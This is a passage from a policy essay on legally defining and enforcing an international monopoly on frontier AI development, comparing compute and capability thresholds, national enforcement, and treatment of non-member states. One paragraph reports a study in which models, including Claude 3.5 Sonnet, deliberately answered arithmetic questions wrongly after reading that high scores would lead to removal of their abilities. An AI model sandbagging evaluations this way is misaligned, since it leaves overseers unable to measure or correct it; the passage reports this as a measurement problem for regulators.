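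The technical body would also have some evidence to act on. Its staff would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and evaluate the resulting models. If a model did better than earlier models of the same size, they would know that methods had improved. This would reveal only methods used under supervision, since a secret laboratory would not submit a better algorithm for inspection. Under the Intelsat for AGI proposal, the organisation itself may change the threshold, and the draft treaty sets no standard of evidence for doing so.

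Each reduction in the threshold extends the ban to more models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, while Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to offset about two years of threefold annual progress, would therefore have brought more than three times as many models under the ban. Many of the people training them would have no ambition to build AGI.

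Lower compute limits are also harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary compute falls. It estimates that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s. At the chips' usual working speed, a site of that size would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. A site with a tenth as many chips, which satellites might well miss, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

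Reporting laws face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to handle the growing number of models or raise their thresholds. California can sensibly raise its threshold if it wants reports only from the leading developers. A ban is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, so an exclusive developer's members would have to lower their threshold in response to the same advances in AI that might lead California to raise its own.

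## Drawing the boundary by capability

A capability rule would reserve AI systems for the exclusive developer based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, because a system that can design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its training took 10²⁷ FLOP or a hundredth of that. Other developers could also keep large models that are harmless. But somebody would have to define the reserved capabilities and test for them early enough for the rule to work.

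### MacAskill's narrower monopoly

MacAskill argues for such a rule in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note he describes as work in progress. Most plans for an international project, including his own earlier ones, reserve all training above some amount of compute for the project. He objects that this stops outsiders from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous ones. He would reserve a training run only if it both exceeds a compute threshold and aims at AI that can "meaningfully automate" machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

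MacAskill would use compute as a first filter. He would set the threshold so high that only a handful of companies would reach it, and the project could then supervise them closely, perhaps by placing its own staff within each company.

He singles out AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from the intelligence explosion it could start. Developers might move quickly from systems they can control to systems they may not be able to control, and a developer with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage. But he now thinks a modest speed-up is more likely than an explosion, which weakens the case for reserving this ability above all others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think at least some acceleration is plausible, but note that there is little empirical evidence yet of a runaway loop and that a shortage of compute could dampen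 one.

MacAskill wants companies outside the monopoly to build what he calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding treaties that benefit both sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly. Governments could fund it through grants, prizes or advance promises to buy. He hopes these systems would help people keep up with rapid change, and that sharing them with countries outside the project would make those countries feel less need to race.

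He would like these systems to become superhuman in their own fields before more general AI arrives, as programs already have in chess and Go. That comparison is too hopeful, because a chess program can train on millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, and nobody can score advice on pension policy that way. If good policy advice requires broad reasoning, outside developers will end up training general models, which will probably also be useful for AI research.

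MacAskill accepts that his approach may prove too difficult. The rule might miss a dangerous capability, or somebody might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. He thinks the benefits could justify a little extra risk.

### ControlAI's forbidden precursors and MAGIC's narrow systems

ControlAI would apply its prohibitions to models of any size. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four: AI that surpasses people at general tasks, AI without a robust argument for its safety, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Read literally, the last prohibition would stop a programmer from using ChatGPT to fix a bug in a spam filter. *A Narrow Path* limits its version of this prohibition to "found systems", which developers discover through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. One reader replied that this still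 seems to cover nearly all useful AI today, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft from 2026, is more careful. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament in September, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that private members' bills very rarely become law. The bill would ban superintelligence for everyone, including the British government, but the members of an exclusive developer could use its definitions.

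The May draft names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. The draft treats automated AI research separately, as a forbidden objective. The offence covers AI that acts with "material autonomy", meaning it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research without anyone approving them before each material stage.

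This definition depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A laboratory could lawfully use a coding model if a researcher approved each plan, but not if the model chose the next experiment itself. This distinction makes sense because people are more likely to lose control of research that they no longer direct. But a company could comply by having an employee approve every plan with little scrutiny. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the precursor skills, but the clause on AI research lacks this wording and needs it.

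Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as the only institution allowed to work "beyond a defined capability level", but they never define that level, and they would enforce the ban through compute. They exempt narrow systems and are fairly relaxed about all models below the frontier, because these take "supervised actions, not autonomous ones". That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less reassuring now that developers connect even small models to software that lets them act on their own.

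### Three borderline models

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a general coding model, which it sells to software firms but which also speeds up AI research. Another uses the same amount to train a biology model that predicts how proteins behave, answers scientists' queries and cannot act on its own. A third uses only 10²³ FLOP to train a small model, which learns to do AI research from the answers of the exclusive developer's best system. The table applies MAGIC's compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and, for MacAskill's rule, the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold from the Intelsat for AGI treaty.

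| Rule | Coding model | Biology model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Reserved | Reserved under the compute limit, exempt as a narrow system | Allowed |
| MacAskill, judged by aim | Allowed if the company is not trying to automate AI research | Allowed if the company is not trying to create dangerous technology | Allowed |
| MacAskill, judged by result | Reserved | Reserved if it can produce engineered pathogens | Allowed |
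| ControlAI's bill | Forbidden if the company builds it for autonomous AI research | Probably allowed, because scientists direct it | Forbidden if the company builds it for autonomous AI research |

MacAskill offers two ways to apply his rule, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the coding model. In the first, a trusted company gets permission for a large run if it accepts oversight and agrees not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the second, the company needs no permission, but making a large model that improves that automation is illegal. A company that only wants to sell accounting software could comply with the first version and violate the second with the same model. The first version also requires someone to judge the company's motives, which the consultants of 1946 avoided by making the operation itself illegal.

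ControlAI's bill poses a different problem for the coding model, because models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking too. If a model becomes materially better at hacking, the bill presumes that its developer ran a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or unreasonably gone ahead.

The MAGIC proposal contradicts itself on the biology model, because it is meant to exempt narrow systems but bans every training run above the limit. MacAskill's rule and ControlAI's bill treat the model differently because they address different dangers. A model that helps a skilled biologist design a pathogen is dangerous even though the biologist directs every step, so MacAskill's rule is better here. The bill might still apply if the model supplied the whole design and the person only carried it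 out.

MacAskill's rule misses the distilled model, which has the ability he wants to reserve but never reaches his compute threshold. ControlAI's bill handles this case better because it has no such threshold. MacAskill could cover such models by dropping the threshold for any model trained on a reserved system's weights or answers. Sanders and Casar's American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has useful wording for the related problem of fine-tuning, since it includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

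### Can anyone measure the reserved capability?

A reader of MacAskill's note doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. The note compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no statute lists every form of it. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that society tolerates vague definitions of ordinary crimes because it can survive a court's mistakes. The essay recommends thresholds as precise as those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

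The missile threshold shows that a capability can be a workable legal boundary. But engineers can calculate a missile's range and then test it, while AI research has no equivalent unit. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering. A model might write excellent code but choose experiments poorly.

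Companies have begun to publish figures from their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, whether or not the work succeeds.

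OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and does not expect research as a whole to speed up by as much as these numbers.

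Anthropic's best-known figure has the same limitation. Claude, its AI model, writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but people now struggle to review it all. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original working time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. A regulator who knew only the share of code that AI wrote could not tell whether research had become 10% faster or twice as fast.

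Outside tests have fallen behind the models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a treaty reserved AI that could do a month of research unaided for the international developer, somebody would have to write month-long tasks and pay experts to do them for comparison.

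Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI would be easier, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research showing that calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also warns that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, so a rule that took effect only at full automation might come too late.

A model may also score lower on a test because it has inferred the test's purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that attempts by AI systems to hide misbehaviour could make safety hard to assess. In one study they cite, researchers gave models text saying that a high arithmetic score would lead the developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers. The models dated from 2024 and the setting was artificial, but a law that reserved every model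 above a certain score for the single developer would create a similar incentive.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination, because none is reliable alone. The metrics include the share of research spending that goes on capital, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Together they would give a regulator a much better picture of a company, but a capability rule has to classify a particular model, and most of the metrics describe the company as a whole. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, even the basic evidence currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A capability rule would at least need a legal duty for companies to report that evidence.

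### Permission before training or a duty to stop

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities. Its researchers had already been experimenting with Astra-class models for weeks. If a law had reserved models with that level of ability for an international body, OpenAI would have broken that law before finding out.

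A regulator could require permission before training begins, but it would have to base its decision on the developer's stated purpose, its data and the results of smaller models. ControlAI's bill would add precautions, such as filtering the training data for material that teaches a precursor skill. These precautions help most when the unwanted skill is separate from the wanted one. For example, a developer can leave out papers on pathogens, but it can hardly train a good coding model without code.

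Alternatively, companies could be required to stop training when a model comes too close to the boundary. MacAskill suggests testing for capabilities at regular intervals during training to determine when a company must halt. ControlAI's bill would let a minister order a halt when a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. Both proposals need tests that work on a partly trained model, whose most worrying abilities may not appear until the last stage of reinforcement learning. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. But reinforcement learning involves running the model thousands of times, so a company would need this evidence before training was complete.

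*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The ban therefore doesn't depend on identifying when AI becomes dangerous. That makes it safer, but it is too broad to have the precision that made a capability rule attractive.

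The most workable arrangement uses compute to decide who must ask for permission, and capability to decide whether they may start and when they must stop. MacAskill's permission system does this, but its high compute threshold leaves smaller models unsupervised. Lowering the threshold would let regulators test more of these models without banning them.

### Companies that already meet the definition

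Some companies may already have systems with the reserved capability. OpenAI's "research intern" system does some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days, and a court could reasonably decide that this "meaningfully" automates AI research. MacAskill's rule covers only new training runs, so OpenAI could keep the system but might not be able to train the next one.

MacAskill expects companies to accept this because they could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. That seems doubtful for companies whose main products write software. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. Any improvement to a general coding tool is likely to help AI researchers too, and a rule that forbade every such improvement would come close to the general ban on frontier training that MacAskill wanted to avoid. His proposal could instead permit models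 up to a stated level of research ability, but somebody would have to measure each model's ability.

ControlAI's May draft has no exemption for existing systems and would take effect three months after becoming law. A company could probably keep selling a coding model, but would have to change how its own British researchers used it. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, which would help it comply. OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would be much harder to reconcile with the bill, even though the company says the system would work under human supervision.

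Sanders and Casar would go further by creating a federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, which on a strict reading could already apply to the best commercial models.

Restricting one model would also shift work to others. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Its allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the loss. Under a capability rule, companies would probably shift their chips to models just below the boundary in the same way. They could use their existing research systems to improve those models, unless the rule restricted using such systems as well as training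 new ones.

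## National laws and regulators that would enforce the monopoly

A treaty can give one developer the exclusive right to train the most capable AI, but the treaty organisation would have no police to enforce it. The companies, chips and data centres would all be on some government's territory. Treaties also bind states rather than companies, and in the United States and Britain a company can usually ignore a treaty until the legislature has written its terms into domestic law. Each member would therefore have to make unlicensed training an offence and appoint a regulator to detect it.

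The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best working model. It requires every member to make the forbidden activities a crime, both on its own territory and for its citizens abroad. Each member also appoints a national authority. Chemical plants that handle more than set quantities of listed substances report to this authority, which forwards their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation sends its own inspectors to check the plants against the declarations.

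The arrangement for chemical weapons suits AI because most data centres, like most chemical plants, would have lawful purposes. But no international body has the right to make chemical weapons, whereas an AI treaty would give one the right to develop frontier AI. Each member's criminal law would therefore have to exempt the international developer, its staff and its suppliers, or the developer's training runs would be illegal.

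### An unlawful training run, step by step

A company in a MAGIC member state that planned a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three thousand times MAGIC's limit, would need about 87 days to complete it on a million H100s running at their usual speed.

The company would first declare the planned training run to its national authority. Belfield points out that companies already plan such runs at length and assess the risks internally, so early notice would add little work. The owner of the data centre should have a separate duty to report the run, so that a company could not hide it unless a second firm lied for it.

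The national authority would refuse, and the law should leave it no choice. If it could make exceptions above the limit, every government would come under pressure to make one for its own leading company. (Under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, the authority would instead forward the application to the international project, which could approve it.)

Inspectors would then check that the company was not using its chips to train a new model. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether they were training a new model or running an old one. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. This would work for chips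 that are supposed to be idle, but in a data centre that serves customers all day, a late answer could simply mean that the chip is doing its normal work.

If the company started the run after being refused, it would pass MAGIC's limit in about 42 minutes. No regulator could discover the run, get an order and enforce it in that time, so the offence has to include preparing a prohibited run as well as completing one. The authority would also need the power to give a halt order to the data centre's owner and its electricity supplier. Miotti's proposed shutdown drills would be poor preparation for this because they rely on contacting the developer or cloud company, and a company that had already ignored a refusal might not respond.

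Stopping the run after a month would leave a partly trained model, already trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any publicly known model. Police should take custody of the weights rather than order the company to delete them, because they could not easily tell whether the company had kept a copy.

The company could appeal its national authority's refusal in a national court. For this to be possible, the authority would have to make the decision formally, since national courts generally cannot review an international organisation's decisions. The court could check the compute estimate and whether the authority followed its procedures, but it should have no power to change the international limit. The training run would have to stay stopped during the appeal. The company could meanwhile use the chips to run its existing models for customers, so a delay of several months would not necessarily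 ruin it.

### What cloud companies' records would show

Hausenloy and colleagues hope to build on records that cloud companies already keep. To bill customers, these companies must know which chips each customer used, how many, and for how long. The run above would use about 2.1 billion chip-hours. Multiplying that by the chips' full rated speed gives a maximum of 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is two and a half times the true figure but close enough to start an investigation.

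The records are much less useful near MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in about a month. The bill for renting that many would look the same whether the customer was training a prohibited model or running a bank's chatbot. A customer could also split the work between two cloud companies, neither of which would see the total. So a government would need a law requiring customers to declare what large rentals were for, and an authority that could combine different providers' records.

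Companies that train models in their own data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do, leave a bigger gap in oversight, because a regulator would be relying on records kept by the company it is checking. Chipmakers and electricity suppliers would provide better evidence, since chipmakers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and electricity suppliers know how much power a site draws. Scher and colleagues would combine such records with surprise inspections, whistleblowers, and the work of police and intelligence agencies. Cloud companies' existing records are a useful start, but most governments would need new laws to collect the rest of this evidence.

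### Certified regulators and treaty duties

*Taking control* proposes that companies working between the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold submit evidence of safety to a regulator certified by MAGIC, and that government inspectors audit that evidence. For example, Miotti suggests that a company might have to show that bypassing its model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

Certification is meant to stop governments from enforcing the rules leniently against their own companies. But Miotti does not say what happens if MAGIC withdraws a regulator's certificate during a training run that the regulator approved. National laws should automatically suspend the approval and send the case to another certified regulator. *Taking control* allows for this transfer because the certified regulator may be national or international.

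Regulators would also need a usable standard of risk. Miotti borrows one from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says requires reactor developers to show a less than 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby. This misstates the Commission's 1986 goal, which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying of cancer. Statisticians can measure that existing risk but have no comparable figure for human extinction, so MAGIC would have to choose a number, and regulators would have little evidence to help them apply it.

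Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would require governments to enforce the two thresholds on their armed forces as well as on companies. They would also have to report how many advanced chips they had and where, rehearse emergency shutdowns, protect whistleblowers and negotiate access for independent evaluators. If they suspected anyone of building highly dangerous AI, they would have to report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a response.

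The draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on domestic enforcement. It calls for each government to take "appropriate measures" but does not require criminal penalties, and it does not extend the ban to citizens abroad. A company could therefore avoid its home country's law by renting chips in a country outside the treaty. Under the draft, a future agency would both enforce the limits and research very powerful systems, but members would have to ban all systems above the threshold, with no exception for an international laboratory. Governments that wanted an exclusive developer would have to add that exception.

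### From notification to approval

Belfield would introduce national controls more gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a frontier training run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power stations do, and outside assessors would review it. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run, as happens with rocket launches. Meanwhile, owners of large data centres would move from registering them to sending regular usage reports and admitting inspectors. Regulators would also start to decide which models companies could release.

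He expects the burden to be small because only a few companies train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year. That is plausible at his threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not at MAGIC's lower one, where regulators would have to supervise many more companies.

Belfield's main sanction is to stop a company that breaks the rules from accumulating advanced chips. This gives a regulator strong leverage over a company that is still growing, but much less over one that already owns a million chips. The regulator would need the halt orders and criminal penalties described above for such a company.

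When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an executive order by President Biden required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield describes his path as incremental, with the first steps already taken, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, undoing the first of those steps in the country with the most frontier developers. A reporting requirement passed by Congress would have been harder to remove.

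### What the law allows in October 2026

No law in force in the EU, the United States or China lets a regulator refuse a training run because it is too large. The table compares the main laws with the bill by Sanders and Casar.

| Law or bill | Notice before a large run | Power to forbid or stop training | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | None based on size, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover |
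| California's SB 53 | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | None | None over training, but officials assess many public services before release | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Plans go to a new federal department | Yes | 20 years in prison, and dissolution for companies |

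The EU's AI Act comes closest to what an exclusive developer would need. Developers have to notify the Commission, which can demand documents and access to a model, and since August 2026 can fine them. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. A company that trained a model only to speed up its own research would fall largely outside it, and this is the use that worries MacAskill most.

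China's rules have a similar gap, because they exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators in California and New York would learn about a dangerous training run either from the safety plans that companies publish or after something had gone wrong.

The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models only when companies agree, as former defence secretary Des Browne complains in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

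The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would supply most of the missing powers. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they would also need authorisation for development. The difference matters because a regulator that only receives plans cannot enforce a monopoly on training.

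According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a dangerous system taken offline or disabled, and the government could confiscate the assets involved in a violation. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison. Sanders and Casar compare the maximum sentence to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, their "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

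The bill by Sanders and Casar is strong enough to enforce a monopoly, but they intend it to ban superintelligence for everyone. Under their summary, the government would seek international agreements against superintelligence, with no exception for an international developer, so Congress would have to add one before the United States could join MAGIC. The bill is also unlikely to pass soon. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee. An earlier bill by Sanders (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would limit future training runs but leave companies free to use the chips they already have.

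### Which country legislates first

Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence within its borders and then recruit other countries. ControlAI and Miotti also put national laws before a treaty. A country that has already legislated can show others that the rules work, and it doesn't have to wait for a summit. Britain would give up relatively little, because companies train most frontier models elsewhere.

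The United States has more to lose. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which gives this objection some support. Congress could answer it by passing the law now but delaying the ban until China and other named countries had enacted their own. The duties to report chips and training runs could begin immediately, because they would cost little and any later agreement would need them.

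### Free speech and a moving limit

American companies would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment likely protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. Engineers write and discuss algorithms as text, whereas weights are machine instructions that nobody can read. They rely mainly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish an encryption program. He won in the lower courts, but the case set no binding precedent.

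A compute limit should survive a free-speech challenge fairly easily because it restricts how long a company may run its chips, regardless of what the model would write. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* raises the opposing argument that restrictions on AI use may regulate speech according to its content. That argument is a more serious problem for capability rules, such as a ban on models that are good at persuading people, because a regulator would have to judge what the models produce.

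Restrictions on research are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A judge might be less willing to suppress a paper on efficient AI training, because its danger depends on what somebody later builds with it.

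Because MIRI's plan restricts research, it carries more legal risk in the United States than MAGIC's. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revised version of the same analysis, warns that it is a starting point and not definitive.

Lowering the limit creates another legal problem. Mark and Scher argue that an American agency would need a new statute before it could license AI, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for the technology. *Taking control* proposes that MAGIC change the limit whenever methods improve. An American court dealt with a similar arrangement in 2006, when environmentalists tried to enforce a decision that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined. The court held that such decisions were not automatically binding in American law, partly because Congress would otherwise have handed lawmaking to an international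 body.

A new limit from MAGIC would bind American companies only after an American agency adopted it, and better algorithms would make the old limit less effective in the meantime. Congress could reduce the delay by writing an annual cut in the limit into the statute and giving the agency emergency powers like those in MIRI's plan. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to specify what right a company has to develop a model and when that right begins. Otherwise, if the agency lowered the limit during an approved training run, the company could argue that the agency had taken away its right to finish.

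### Compensation and competition

The companies would have a reasonable moral case for compensation, because investors spent hundreds of billions of dollars on lawful businesses. The government would close part of those businesses and give the work to someone else, whereas a ban on a poison stops everyone from selling it.

The legal case for compensating AI companies is weaker, at least in the United States. In 1887, the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed a brewery's owners nothing after banning alcohol, because a ban to protect public health or safety did not take their property. A ban on frontier development would also leave AI companies with their chips, which they could use to run existing models. If the government seized chips or weights and gave them to the international developer, it would probably have to pay, because the Court ruled in 2015 that the government owed compensation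 for claiming part of farmers' raisin crops. Foreign investors might have separate claims under investment treaties. Even where they owe nothing, governments might be wise to offer compensation, such as shares in the international developer, because it would be cheaper than years of lawsuits.

Competition law is a problem mainly for arrangements not backed by legislation. If the leading companies agreed to stop training larger models, prosecutors could treat the agreement as a cartel. Exclusive deals with chipmakers would also expose Belfield's partnership to legal challenge. A legislature can solve this by requiring or expressly permitting the conduct.

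Legislation authorizing a monopoly would not remove the harms that competition law is meant to prevent. A sole developer could overcharge for its models, pay researchers less because they could not move to a competitor, and take years to fix a bad product. Supporters see rivalry between developers as a danger, which is an argument against competition in building advanced models but does not justify letting the developer charge what it likes for using them. Governments could regulate its prices and require equal access, as they do with electricity grids.

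### Europe, the American states and the armed forces

The EU could not adopt the whole package alone. It passed the AI Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, and its court has struck down a ban on tobacco advertising for doing too little to help that market. The court later upheld an EU ban on selling a type of oral tobacco, so a ban on large training runs might survive, especially if different national limits were already splitting the market. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so individual governments would probably have to join the AI treaty alongside the EU and pass their own laws for military work.

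In the United States, a monopoly on frontier AI would need a federal law, because it would restrict AI development and states are poorly placed to do that for the whole country. According to the Harvard Law Review, an executive order directs the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* explains that a proposed federal framework would give states more freedom to regulate the use of AI than its development.

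The monopoly would be hardest to enforce against armed forces and intelligence agencies. Their governments can argue that inspections would expose secrets, and that a country should not give up a weapon its enemies might be building. But exempting them would defeat the purpose of the monopoly, because every other government would want the same exemption.

National laws often leave out governments' own AI projects. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems made solely for military or national security purposes. The summary of the American bill says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so the ban might not cover it. ControlAI's British bill avoids this problem by naming the government.

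Enforcing even an explicit ban would require inspectors who can enter military laboratories, and a civilian regulator would normally lack the security clearance. A member state could appoint a cleared inspector who reported to the legislature, but other countries would have little reason to trust that inspector's findings unless international inspectors could enter too. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors access to military sites, but the American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If each member of an AI treaty kept a similar power, inspectors could be sure of access only to commercial data centres.

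## States that stay outside or break the agreement

National laws can protect a monopoly only in the countries that pass them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A company in a country that had not joined could therefore train a model of any size without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

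The UN Security Council could impose a ban on states that had not joined. It set a precedent in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council could bind a state like Brazil, which has no veto, but China and the United States could each block a resolution. Without a resolution, members would have to persuade, bargain with or pressure the states outside the agreement.

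### Benefits for countries in good standing

Forethought's draft treaty rewards non-member countries that have "verifiably" refrained from unapproved frontier training and have not hacked or otherwise attacked members. These countries get a fraction of the profits, access to the models the project opens to outsiders, and the right to trade in products developed by AI. Members also promise to give them a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define, and not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

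A treaty can legally offer rights to non-members on conditions. The Montreal Protocol, which bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, similarly lets its members exempt a non-member that they find to be in full compliance.

Good standing has three drawbacks for a country that stays outside the agreement. To prove that it has not trained a large model, the country would have to let someone check its data centres, so it would accept much of the burden of membership without getting a vote. Only members may buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as H100s or better, so outsiders would depend on renting the project's models. Members could also withdraw the status by a two-thirds vote, and the draft gives the country no right to a hearing.

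The money goes to the wrong countries, because half of the equity reserved for countries in good standing is split equally among them, regardless of population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, Fiji would receive about $280 per person, while India, which is far more likely to be able to build a rival, would receive about $6.

### Refusing to sell chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on nuclear exports to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. Exporters would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Those safeguards would regulate frontier training but not forbid it, so the members of an exclusive developer would also have to require buyer countries to ban it as a condition of sale.

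The agreement would develop in four phases. Exporters would first give every chip an identity number and log its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then record who was responsible for each chip and audit some of them at random. In the third phase, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, such as a way to check their location. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away. Exporters would not refuse to supply countries that had not joined the agency until the fourth phase.

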